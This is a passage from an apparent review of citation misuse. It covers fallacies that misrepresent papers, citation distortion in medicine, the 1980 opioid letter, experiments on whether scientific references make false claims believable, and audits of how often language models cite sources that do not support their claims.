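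Beers and colleagues caution that people who argue with governors on Twitter are unusually engaged in politics, and that this setting may have drawn out anti-mask views. The totals are therefore a poor measure of public opinion. The researchers coded whether each citation was negative, but not whether the source supported the claim attached to it. Their evidence of selective and deceptive quotation consists of individual cases, which can't show how often either side misused citations.

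### A formal model of the gap

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model and used it to build a dataset, also called MISSCI. They treat the false claim as the conclusion of an argument that is partly unspoken. Let P be what the paper accurately reports, c̄ the false claim, and P̄ the false assumptions that someone must add. The arrow ⇒ means "gives strong support to", which is weaker than strict proof, because a study rarely proves a general claim. Then:

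- P ⇏ c̄ (the paper alone does not support the claim)
- P ∪ P̄ ⇒ c̄ (the paper and the false assumptions together do)

For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 relies on a study in which chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus. That finding is accurate, but other facts in the study give at least two reasons why it does not establish the claim.

| Fact in the study | False assumption needed | Type of fallacy |
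|---|---|---|
| The researchers used cells grown in a laboratory | A drug that works in cells works in people, because people are made of cells | Composition |
| They tested the virus that causes SARS | The virus that causes COVID-19 responds in the same way | False equivalence |

Both assumptions are necessary. If the drug worked in people but only against SARS, the claim about COVID-19 would still lack support.

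The researchers collected 527 articles from Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. Annotators judged 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a misrepresented publication. The team reconstructed 184 arguments from these links, with 435 gaps, an average of 2.4 per argument. They sorted the false assumptions into nine classes. In the table below, the examples of false equivalence and composition come from the dataset, and the others are invented.

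| Class | The error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Using an unclear phrase, or one word in two senses | A "significant" fall in blood pressure must be a large one |
| Impossible expectations | Rejecting something useful because it is imperfect | Some vaccinated people fell ill, so the vaccine is useless |
| False equivalence | Treating two things as the same because they share a trait | The virus's spike protein inhibits DNA repair, so COVID-19 vaccines do too |
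| False dilemma | Allowing only two options | Exercise relieved depression, so medication can't |
| Biased sample | Generalising from an unrepresentative group | Most patients at a sleep clinic sleep badly, so most adults do |
| Hasty generalisation | Generalising from too few cases | Three of four patients recovered, so the drug cures most people |
| Causal oversimplification | Treating an association or one factor as the whole cause | People who take vitamins live longer, so vitamins extend life |
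| Composition or division | Applying what is true of a part to the whole, or the reverse | The drug works in cells, so it works in people |
| Exclusion | Ignoring evidence that counts against the claim | A trial reported less pain, so the drug is safe, whatever side effects it found |

The classes overlap. The misreading of Long's review could count as ambiguity, because "no differences" changes its meaning between the review and the claim, or as exclusion, because the websites left out what the review compared. Annotators who found the same gap agreed only moderately on its class (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Exclusion was the most common class, partly because annotators used it when nothing else fitted. For some claims, it was the only class that fitted. One such claim, that spike proteins from vaccines can damage blood vessels, relied on a study whose conclusion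 was that vaccination could protect against such damage.

A reconstructed argument shows what someone who had read the whole paper would have to assume to reach the claim, but not what the person who made the claim was thinking. Someone who skimmed the chloroquine study may never have noticed that the researchers used cells, and so never consciously assumed that the results applied to people. The model therefore can't distinguish deceit from carelessness. The dataset also can't show how common each fallacy is in everyday misinformation, because it includes only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, most of them about COVID-19.

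The MISSCI annotators worked from summaries that fact-checkers had written for ordinary readers, which tend to make the gaps obvious. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched the papers themselves for 114 of the arguments and found a matching passage for 88.6% of the accurate premises and 72.0% of the facts that exposed a gap. The full paper therefore often contains the information that shows what is wrong with the claim, but a reader would still have to recognise its significance. For example, the chloroquine passage refers to "Vero E6 cells" and drug concentrations, with no plain warning that the result may not apply to patients.

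The model also covers only one paper at a time, and annotators ignored evidence from other research. This works for the quotations from Leung's and Long's papers, but not for a page that omits an author's later work or shows only one side of the literature, because the missing information is in other papers.

### How often scientists misquote each other

Scientists also cite papers for things the papers don't show. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. They count any statement attributed to a source as a quotation. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contained an error and 8.0% contained a major one, which usually means the source did not support the statement at all. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source had described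 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some statements cited to a review instead of the original study.

Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate between 5% and 46%. They found no sign of improvement since the 1980s. No comparable figure exists for the mask pages, so we don't know whether their writers misquote papers more often than medical researchers do.

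Errors can also pass from one paper to the next. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) used software to match about 13 million citing sentences with the most similar finding in the cited paper, and scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence reported the finding. A low score means that the information changed, but the citing sentence may still be true. When researchers cited both an original paper and a later paper that had described it poorly, their own descriptions of the original tended to be less faithful too, possibly because they relied on the later paper's summary.

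A whole field can drift in one direction. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to this belief, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures them. Greenberg examined 675 citations across 242 papers and found several distortions:

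- **Citation bias:** Four papers with supportive data received 94% of the citations to experimental evidence, while six papers that weakened or refuted the belief shared the other 6%.
- **Citation diversion:** One study found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as support.
- **Citation transmutation:** One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage, as if this were established.
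- **Dead-end citation:** Of 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid appears early, nine led to papers that did not discuss the timing at all.

Citation bias resembles the way mask pages collected papers by stance, and citation diversion resembles deceptive quotation. But researchers ignored the unfavourable papers, while the anti-mask pages attacked them. Greenberg suggests that many researchers may not have known about these papers, since no review article mentioned them. A strong bias can therefore develop without most people intending it. Greenberg examined only one belief, and the percentages may not be typical. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* uses similar citation networks outside medicine to trace claims about irrigation, food and water through thousands of documents.

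### The 1980 letter on opioids

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction among hospital patients. The letter reported four cases among 11,882 people who received opioids, or about one in 3,000, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*. In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues (a different Leung from the mask researcher) published an analysis in the same journal of how authors had used the letter. The letter had been cited 608 times by March 2017, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. In 72% of those citations, authors used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and in 81% they did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

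Porter and Jick's letter was about patients who received opioids in hospital. To apply it to someone who takes opioids at home for months because of a bad back, a doctor has to assume that such patients become addicted no more often than hospital patients. Porter and Jick had no evidence on that. Juurlink told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were also too limited to rule out further cases, including some that doctors discovered after patients had gone home. One author nevertheless cited the letter to support the claim that a group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction".

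Drug companies had a commercial reason to use research in this way. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* found 15 scientific articles mentioned across 3,666 documents that supported five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive. Another was that patients who seem addicted may have "pseudoaddiction", seeking more opioids because doctors have undertreated their pain. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that discussed this idea and none that tested it empirically.

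Experts disagree about how much the letter mattered. Juurlink called it the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers persuade doctors that addiction was not a concern. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubted that the letter alone had a profound effect on patient care. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale, but marketing for the drug could have increased both citations and prescriptions. The citation counts show how authors used the letter, but not how many doctors would have prescribed differently without it.

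## Do scientific references make false claims written by people more believable?

In most experiments, people find a false claim more believable when the text draws on science. The effect is clearest when an article quotes scientists and much smaller when researchers change only whether a text names its sources.

### False articles that quote scientists

O'Brien and colleagues ran four experiments in the United States in 2020. In each, some participants read a false article that quoted scientists and described their research, while the others read a version that quoted activists. Experiment 1 used the story about the fictional Valza virus. Experiment 2 repeated it with 472 people who roughly matched the US population on age, income, education and other traits. Experiment 3, with 605 people, used material from real websites claiming that genetically modified (GM) foods cause tumours and that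 the agrochemical company Monsanto hid the evidence. Experiment 4, with 382 people, reused one of the GM articles.

The table gives average belief on a scale from 1 to 5, first for the version with scientists and then for the version with activists.

| Experiment | All readers | High trust in science | Low trust in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (virus) | 3.79 vs 3.38 | 3.77 vs 2.90 | 3.82 vs 3.90 |
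| 2 (virus) | 3.52 vs 3.08 | 3.48 vs 2.83 | 3.55 vs 3.32 |
| 3 (GM foods) | 3.72 vs 3.33 | 3.59 vs 2.98 | 3.96 vs 3.77 |
| 4 (GM foods) | 3.67 vs 3.12 | not measured | not measured |

The version with scientists scored 0.39 to 0.55 points higher every time. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

### Why readers who trust science moved most

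Participants in the first three experiments also rated eight statements about science, such as "scientific theories are trustworthy". The high-trust and low-trust columns show the researchers' estimates for someone one standard deviation above or below the average trust score.

In Experiment 1, quoting scientists raised belief by 0.87 points among trusting readers. Among distrustful readers it changed belief by −0.08 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between these two effects, 0.95 points, is the interaction between quoting scientists and the reader's trust.

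Distrustful readers largely believed the story even when it came from activists. Trusting readers were a full point more sceptical of that version, but quoting scientists raised their belief to roughly the level that distrustful readers already had. Trust in science seems to have protected people from the story when activists told it, and most of that protection disappeared when it quoted scientists. This did not make trusting readers more gullible than distrustful ones. In Experiment 3, they believed the scientists' version less than distrustful readers believed the activists' version (3.59 against 3.77).

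The interaction was weaker in Experiments 2 and 3, at about 0.42 points in each. In Experiment 2, it was statistically significant in the model the researchers selected as the best fit (p = 0.024), but not in the full model with every possible interaction (p = 0.137).

Careless answering could also explain part of the pattern. Agreeing with any of the six belief items raises the belief score, so someone who ticks "agree" throughout scores 4 on belief. But five of the eight trust items express distrust, and the researchers reversed their scores, so the same person scores only 2.75 on trust, below the Experiment 1 average of 3.25. Participants who barely read either version would therefore look like distrustful believers whom scientists don't influence. O'Brien and colleagues excluded people who failed to write "yes" in a blank box, but a survey error made this check unusable in Experiment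 3.

The researchers also tested how well participants understood research methods. One question asked for the best evidence that a moving dumbbell builds strength, and the correct answer was a trial comparing its users with people who used ordinary dumbbells. People with higher scores believed the false articles less on average. In Experiment 3, however, quoting scientists raised belief more among high scorers than among low scorers. This happened only with the article that described a peer-reviewed experiment in detail. The researchers suggest that people with methodological training learn to look for such details. The virus experiments did not show this pattern.

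### Changing how people read

The first three experiments measured trust without changing it, so trusting readers may have differed from others in some way that explains the result. In Experiment 4, the researchers tried to change participants' frame of mind before they read the article. Participants listed three examples of people needing to think for themselves, of science benefiting humanity, or, as a control, of unusual landscapes.

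| Exercise before reading | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Thinking for oneself | 3.23 |
| Benefits of science | 3.40 |
| Landscapes | 3.54 |

The exercise on thinking for oneself lowered belief by 0.31 points compared with the control, a little over half the 0.55 points that quoting scientists added. Its effect did not differ significantly between the two versions of the article, so it seems to have made people more sceptical in general. It might also have lowered belief in a true article, but the experiment did not include one.

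O'Brien and colleagues expected the exercise on the benefits of science to make the scientists' version more convincing, but found no significant evidence that it did. Listing three examples may be too brief a task to change anyone's trust in science. Even so, the evidence that trust itself makes people vulnerable to false claims remains correlational.

Another problem was that 231 of the 613 participants failed the attention check, so the averages above exclude them. The main results were similar when the researchers included them.

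### Voting to share the article

In the first three experiments, participants also voted on whether to share the article. The table shows the estimated proportion who voted yes, again with the scientists' version first.

| Experiment | High trust in science | Low trust in science |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% vs 59% | 90% vs 92% |
| 2 | 58% vs 46% | 59% vs 53% |
| 3 | 78% vs 49% | 89% vs 90% |

The results for votes are less consistent than those for belief. In Experiment 1, quoting scientists had no significant effect overall, although it did among trusting readers. In Experiment 2, where the question was about sharing the article online, quoting scientists raised votes overall, but the difference between trusting and distrustful readers was not significant. In Experiment 3, both the overall increase and the difference between the two groups were significant.

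The largest ratio in the table is 1.6 (78% against 49%), while scientific-looking posts on Telegram got two to three times as many forwards. The two measures are hard to compare, because each forward on Telegram can lead to more.

### What changed besides the references

O'Brien and colleagues changed who was speaking in the article, and with that how much research it described, rather than just adding a link to the same article. A speaker's status can affect readers by itself. *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?* (Eika and Sandnes, 2022) describes an experiment in which students read conflicting claims and endorsed a professor's over a junior researcher's.

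The activists may also have put some readers off. The experiments had no version of the article without a named speaker, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 3.38 and 3.79 in Experiment 1 came from the activists lowering the score and how much from the scientists raising it.

### Naming a source and changing nothing else

A meta-analysis of persuasion experiments, *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), gives a better idea of what a citation does by itself. In 13 of the comparisons it covers, with 2,106 participants in total, two messages gave the same information and differed only in whether they named their sources. The average correlation between naming sources and persuasion was 0.073 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.128).

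For two groups of equal size, a correlation r can be converted into a difference of d standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.073 corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. On the belief scale in Experiment 1, that would be about 0.14 points, or about a third of the 0.41-point gap between the scientists' and activists' versions.

Ten other comparisons changed something else in the message as well. Their average correlation of 0.050 was not distinguishable from zero. So changing several features at once does not always have a larger effect, and the large gap in the virus experiment may be due more to the particular speakers.

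Naming sources seemed to increase a message's credibility more than its persuasiveness. People may find a message more credible because it names its sources and still not change their minds. The average correlation with credibility was 0.169 in the comparisons that changed nothing else, but there were only four of them, and the confidence interval is wide, from 0.028 to 0.311.

People would probably respect most of the named sources. Two studies tested weaker sources, and citing them was less persuasive than citing nothing in one study but more persuasive in the other. The available studies did not show that authors with poor reputations gain the most from citing a respectable source, although nearly all of these studies changed other features too.

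Many of these experiments concerned opinions on subjects such as capital punishment, where values matter as well as facts. Putnam and Phelps (2017), in *The citation effect*, tested factual claims and found that in-text citations "moderately increase belief in trivia claims". "Moderately" does not necessarily mean a medium-sized effect in the statistical sense. Trivia is also a fairly easy test, because few readers have an existing opinion to give up.

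Repeating a false claim may do more to make it believable than citing a scientific source. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which people rated repeated statements about 0.50 standard deviations truer than new ones. In the paper's own experiments, both repetition and a credible source raised perceived truth. The experiments did not replicate an earlier finding that pictures raise it even when they provide no evidence. None of these studies directly compared repeating a claim with linking to a journal.

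### Making a text look scientific

Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues (2025), in *The illusion of credibility*, edited pseudoscientific posts from X about climate change, evolution and healthcare. They added signs of science to some versions, such as a statistical graph in a post about homeopathy, and removed them from others, such as a graph in a climate-denial post that they replaced with a generic weather image. The 660 participants saw each pseudoscientific post beside a scientific one on the same topic, chose the more appealing post and rated how scientific both were.

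Posts with added signs of science seemed more scientific. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the signs from a survey about what makes posts look scientific. The effect varied by topic, and for healthcare, only the difference between posts with signs added and posts with signs removed was significant.

The researchers did not ask participants in the main experiment whether they believed the posts. They dropped the credibility question because ratings of how scientific and how credible a post was had correlated strongly (r = 0.78) in the earlier survey of 108 people. But that correlation does not show that adding a graph also raises credibility.

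The results for choices were also weak and give little support to the paper's conclusion that a scientific appearance attracts clicks. The preregistered test found no significant effect on how many pseudoscientific posts each participant chose. A significant difference appeared only when the researchers divided participants into those who chose at least one such post and those who chose none. Even then, adding signs of science made a significant difference only when compared with removing them, not with leaving the original posts unchanged.

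In 186 cases, a participant chose the pseudoscientific post and rated it as more scientific than the genuine one. The paper gives this as 39% of all clicks, but 660 participants made 1,980 choices, so the share would be about 9%. The 39% is probably the share of only those choices that went to pseudoscientific posts.

Research on accurate science communication finds a similar difference between trust and belief. *How to Communicate Science to the Public?* (König, Altenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 171 publications and recommends including citations and expert sources, partly because these can raise trust in science. It bases this partly on two studies of how lay readers respond to signs of scientific writing: *It should at least seem scientific!* (Thomm and Bromme, 2012) and *Is It Believable When It's Scientific?* (Bromme, Scharrer and Stadtler, 2015). But the review found no consistent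 evidence that citations affect factual knowledge or belief in misconceptions, and it warns that they can make a text harder to follow.

A scientific style may still be worth using to gain readers' trust. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues) tested this with 1,467 lay readers, using short summaries that varied in how scientific and how easy they seemed. Readers' trust depended more on how scientific a summary seemed than on how easy it was to read.

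Readers may also judge the reference itself. Eika and Sandnes asked 148 students which details made a reference seem trustworthy. The number of citations and a recent date mattered most, while authors' names and the type of publication mattered less. But a high citation count can come from misuse, as it did for the 1980 letter on opioids, and a student who looked up that count could have trusted the letter because of it. Eika and Sandnes did not test whether a trusted reference makes a false claim more believable.

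### How large the effect is, and for whom

The table puts the main estimates on the same scale. The first three rows come from pooled results of the experiments with scientists and activists, and the last two from the persuasion studies that changed only whether a message named its sources.

| Change to the text | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
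| Scientists replace activists, all readers | Belief | 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.52 |
| Scientists replace activists, high trust | Belief | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
| Scientists replace activists, low trust | Belief | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Sources named | Persuasion | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Sources named | Credibility | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.65 |

The 0.50 for trusting readers may be too low, because their raw gaps in the first three experiments, 0.61 to 0.87 points, equal about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations.

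The best available estimate for the effect of a citation alone is probably 0.15. If 50 out of 100 readers would lean towards believing a claim without a citation, an effect of 0.15 would raise that to about 56, and an effect of 0.43 would raise it to about 67, assuming that belief follows a bell curve. The smaller effect could still matter for a post with a large audience, but it is easy to miss in an experiment. Researchers would need about 700 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Experiment 1 had about 265, which would give only about a 40% chance.

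It is also unclear whether a citation alone persuades mainly people who trust science. The persuasion meta-analysis does not divide readers by trust, and the experiments that do also changed the speaker, so they don't isolate the effect of the citation.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of attaching a real paper to a claim it does not support. The GM articles came closest, since they mentioned a real 2012 study by Séralini and colleagues, which the journal later retracted. But that study did report tumours in rats that ate GM maize, and the main problem was the study's quality. The experiment did not test whether readers noticed any gap between the study and the articles' broader claims.

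If readers never open the source, a misused paper should affect their belief in the claim about as much as a supportive paper with an equally suitable title, because the two citations look the same. Readers who open the misused paper might notice that it doesn't support the claim and believe the claim less, or they might see a respectable abstract on the right topic and believe the claim more.

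## Why do language models cite real papers for claims those papers do not support?

Language models are much better at finding a page on the right topic than at writing a sentence that the page supports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

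A wrong citation can arise in several ways, and some are more likely than others to produce a source that doesn't exist.

| What the model does | Likelier error |
|---|---|
| Recalls a reference from training | Fabricated citation |
| Retrieves a page and overstates it | Misused citation |
| Writes the answer, then looks for a source | Misused citation |
| Accepts a false premise in the question | Misused citation if it can search, fabricated if it can't |
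| Broadens a paper's conclusion in a summary | Misused citation |
| Relies on retracted or weak work | Often neither, because the paper may really support the claim |

### Two measures of support

Researchers use two standard measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Citation precision, also called citation accuracy, is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are supported by their own citations. Here is an invented answer with ten factual statements.

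| Statements | Citations on each | Does the source support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One | Yes |
| 6 | Two | One does, the other doesn't |
| 7 | One | No |
| 8 to 10 | None | No source to check |

Six of the answer's eight citations support their statements, so precision is 6/8, or 75%. Statements 1 to 6 have support, so recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the model had cited a source only for statement 1, precision would be 100% and recall 10%.

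In this answer, three of the four unsupported statements have no citation, and only two citations are misused. A recall of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the other 40% of statements carry misused citations.

Some audits measure recall more leniently. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) check each statement against every source in the same answer. If the source for statement 1 also supports statement 8, this answer would score 70%, even though a reader who doubts statement 8 has no link to follow. They also report the share of answers in which every statement has support, and this answer would fail that test.

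### Recalling a reference from training

A model without retrieval assembles a reference piece by piece from names, title words and journals that tended to appear together in its training text. The pieces are more likely to belong to the same paper if that paper is famous. If it is obscure, the most likely next word may come from a different paper. In Nature, Joe Shockman, who heads the citation-checking company Grounded AI, calls these mixed references "Frankenstein" citations.

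Some citations closely resemble a real paper but change its title. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, a model recommending cancer treatments cited a 2021 article in the journal *eLife*. The article's real title is "Analysis of long and short enhancers in melanoma cell states" (enhancers are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on). The model dropped "Analysis of" and added that the enhancers "are enriched in cell-type–specific enhancer function", which turned the name of a subject into a reported result.

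Zhao and colleagues found that when the authors in a fabricated reference matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more than the authors in comparable real references. This fits the idea that models favour names that appear often in their training text.

In January 2024, Wu and colleagues asked five systems 1,200 medical questions. Without web search, 69% of GPT-4's links led to a working page, compared with 41% to 62% for three other models. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for a sample of the dead links and found saved copies of at most 6.5%, so most of the dead links probably pointed to pages that had never existed.

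Newer models seem less likely to invent references outright. According to Information for Practice's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 in 2025 that fake citations had become less frequent. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a wholly fabricated reference, but that the model's references still consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

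### Retrieving a page and overstating it

A model that uses retrieval can base each sentence of its answer on the retrieved pages, on patterns from training or on both, and the link at the end appears to cover all of it. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The tool described a real paper's method correctly but credited the work to someone named Kulkarni, who was not an author. Kulkarni had published a different paper on the same subject, so the researchers suspect the name came from training.

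Deep research tools often divide the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a model with different tasks. One agent extracts text from pages, another turns the extracts into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took samples of each agent's output in three open-source systems and checked them against the material that the agent had received. These are the results for Nvidia's AI-Q:

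| Output | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from a single page | 3.8% |
| Summaries of all the pages from one search | 62.0% |
| Research notes | 70.8% |
| The orchestrator's text | 30.9% |

The mistakes counted here include missing citations, but 79% of those in the research notes were claims that the agent's input did not support. In a second system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had a mistake. Models therefore seem to report one page fairly faithfully and to make more mistakes when they combine several. But AI-Q used a small model for its notes and a much stronger one for the final report, so the difference in models may explain part of this pattern.

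The third system, TrajectoryKit, used a small model throughout. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it. Citation recall was 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q. In MS-Agent and AI-Q, most mistakes in the final reports were missing or incomplete citations. Unsupported claims made up about 31% of AI-Q's mistakes and 11% of MS-Agent's.

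Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes. Across 50 research questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

More searching may make misused citations more common. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before answering. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the linked pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. But their software treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If the reports with more searches had longer passages per link, the score would fall even if the models used each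 page as accurately as before.

### Writing the answer first and finding a source afterwards

A system can also write an answer and only then look for sources to attach. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tests this approach alongside two others: citing while writing, and writing only from a fixed set of sources.

Suppose a model writes that walking 10,000 steps a day halves the risk of heart disease, and the system then searches for support. It finds a study in which people who walked more had less heart disease. The system cites the study because its topic and wording closely match the sentence, even though the study doesn't report that figure and can't show that walking was the cause. The paper is real, but the model wrote the claim before the search, and the claim remains too strong unless the system revises it.

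Saxena and others, cited by Onweller and colleagues, compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards, and found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how many of the citations are correct. Outsiders usually can't see which order a commercial chatbot follows, so they can't easily tell how many of its misused citations result from that order.

### Accepting a false premise in the question

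Someone might ask a chatbot, "Which study showed that phone masts destroy the immune system?" A direct answer has to name a study. A model without retrieval may invent one, while a model with retrieval may find the paper on warmed immune cells and present it as the study the user wanted.

The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to almost 80% of questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but to only about 30% of those based on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They suggest that forum questions may contain false premises that models tend to affirm. They did not test this explanation, and the gap could also arise because forum questions are more open-ended, which makes a single page less likely to cover the whole answer.

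*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 168 debate questions, including leading ones such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The share of answers from deep research tools that left out one side of the debate ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot Think Deeper. GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. These results show that models follow the slant of a question, but they are weak evidence that models misuse citations, because a one-sided answer may still describe each of its sources correctly, as some of the web pages about masks did.

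### Broadening a paper's conclusion

Changing a few words in a summary can turn a narrow result into a general one. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of change, shown here with invented examples.

| Change | Original | Summary |
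|---|---|---|
| From a stated number to a whole group | Most participants with arthritis benefited | People with arthritis benefit |
| From past to present tense | The drug reduced pain | The drug reduces pain |
| From a finding to advice | Patients who took the drug had less pain | Doctors should recommend the drug |

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models had the lowest rates. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in frequency is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

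ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts contained broad conclusions more often when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written after a simple request and 80 of those written after the request for accuracy.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader wording was justified. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" does little harm when the evidence is strong, so their rates probably overstate how often a summary misuses its source. When a summary does misuse its source, the error is easy to miss because the citation still leads to the right paper on the drug.

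### Citing retracted or weak work

A model can also accurately report a paper that is unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models described most of the papers as not retracted (82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B).

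The models often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. When they did identify a retracted paper, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. When given the full text of articles that had not been retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

These papers had attracted a lot of attention, so models probably have even less information about the retraction of obscure papers. A model with web search could look up a paper's retraction status, but Thelwall did not test whether models do so.

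In another test, ChatGPT described specific claims from retracted articles as true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and as false in only 1% of cases, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. Some of those claims may be true, since a retraction doesn't prove a paper's conclusion false, but a careful answer would still mention the retraction.

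Retrieval brings in weak web pages as well as weak papers, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) checks both whether the cited sources are credible and whether they support the answer.

### How often recent systems misuse sources

The table shows the results that Onweller and colleagues published in May 2026 for six of the commercial models. The last column is a form of citation precision.

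| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Pages that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models did not always use their sources better. GPT-5.4 scored lower on support than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. A language model judged both topic and support, and it had to fail any claim whose support was uncertain, so the last column somewhat understates support.

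Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report both standard measures for systems they tested in August 2025, using the lenient version of recall. They count only statements that help answer the question.

| System | Citations that support their statement | Statements that any listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 9.8% |
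| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 41.1% |

Several of these figures are doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a precision of 58% implies three or four accurate citations per report. Yet the last column shows that almost none of its roughly seven relevant statements had any support. Copilot's figures are inconsistent in the same way. The software also failed to open about 15% of the pages, some of them paywalled, so a statement that relies on a subscription journal could wrongly appear unsupported.

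Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using their automated method, SourceCheckup. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

That 30% can include statements for which the model gave no sources, so it is not the rate of misused citations. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 with web search had almost the same rate, 31%, but more than 20% of its answers contained no sources. If those answers were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points. That leaves about one statement in ten for which the model gave sources and none of them supported it. The automated judgements seem sound, since doctors agreed with the method on 105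 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported.

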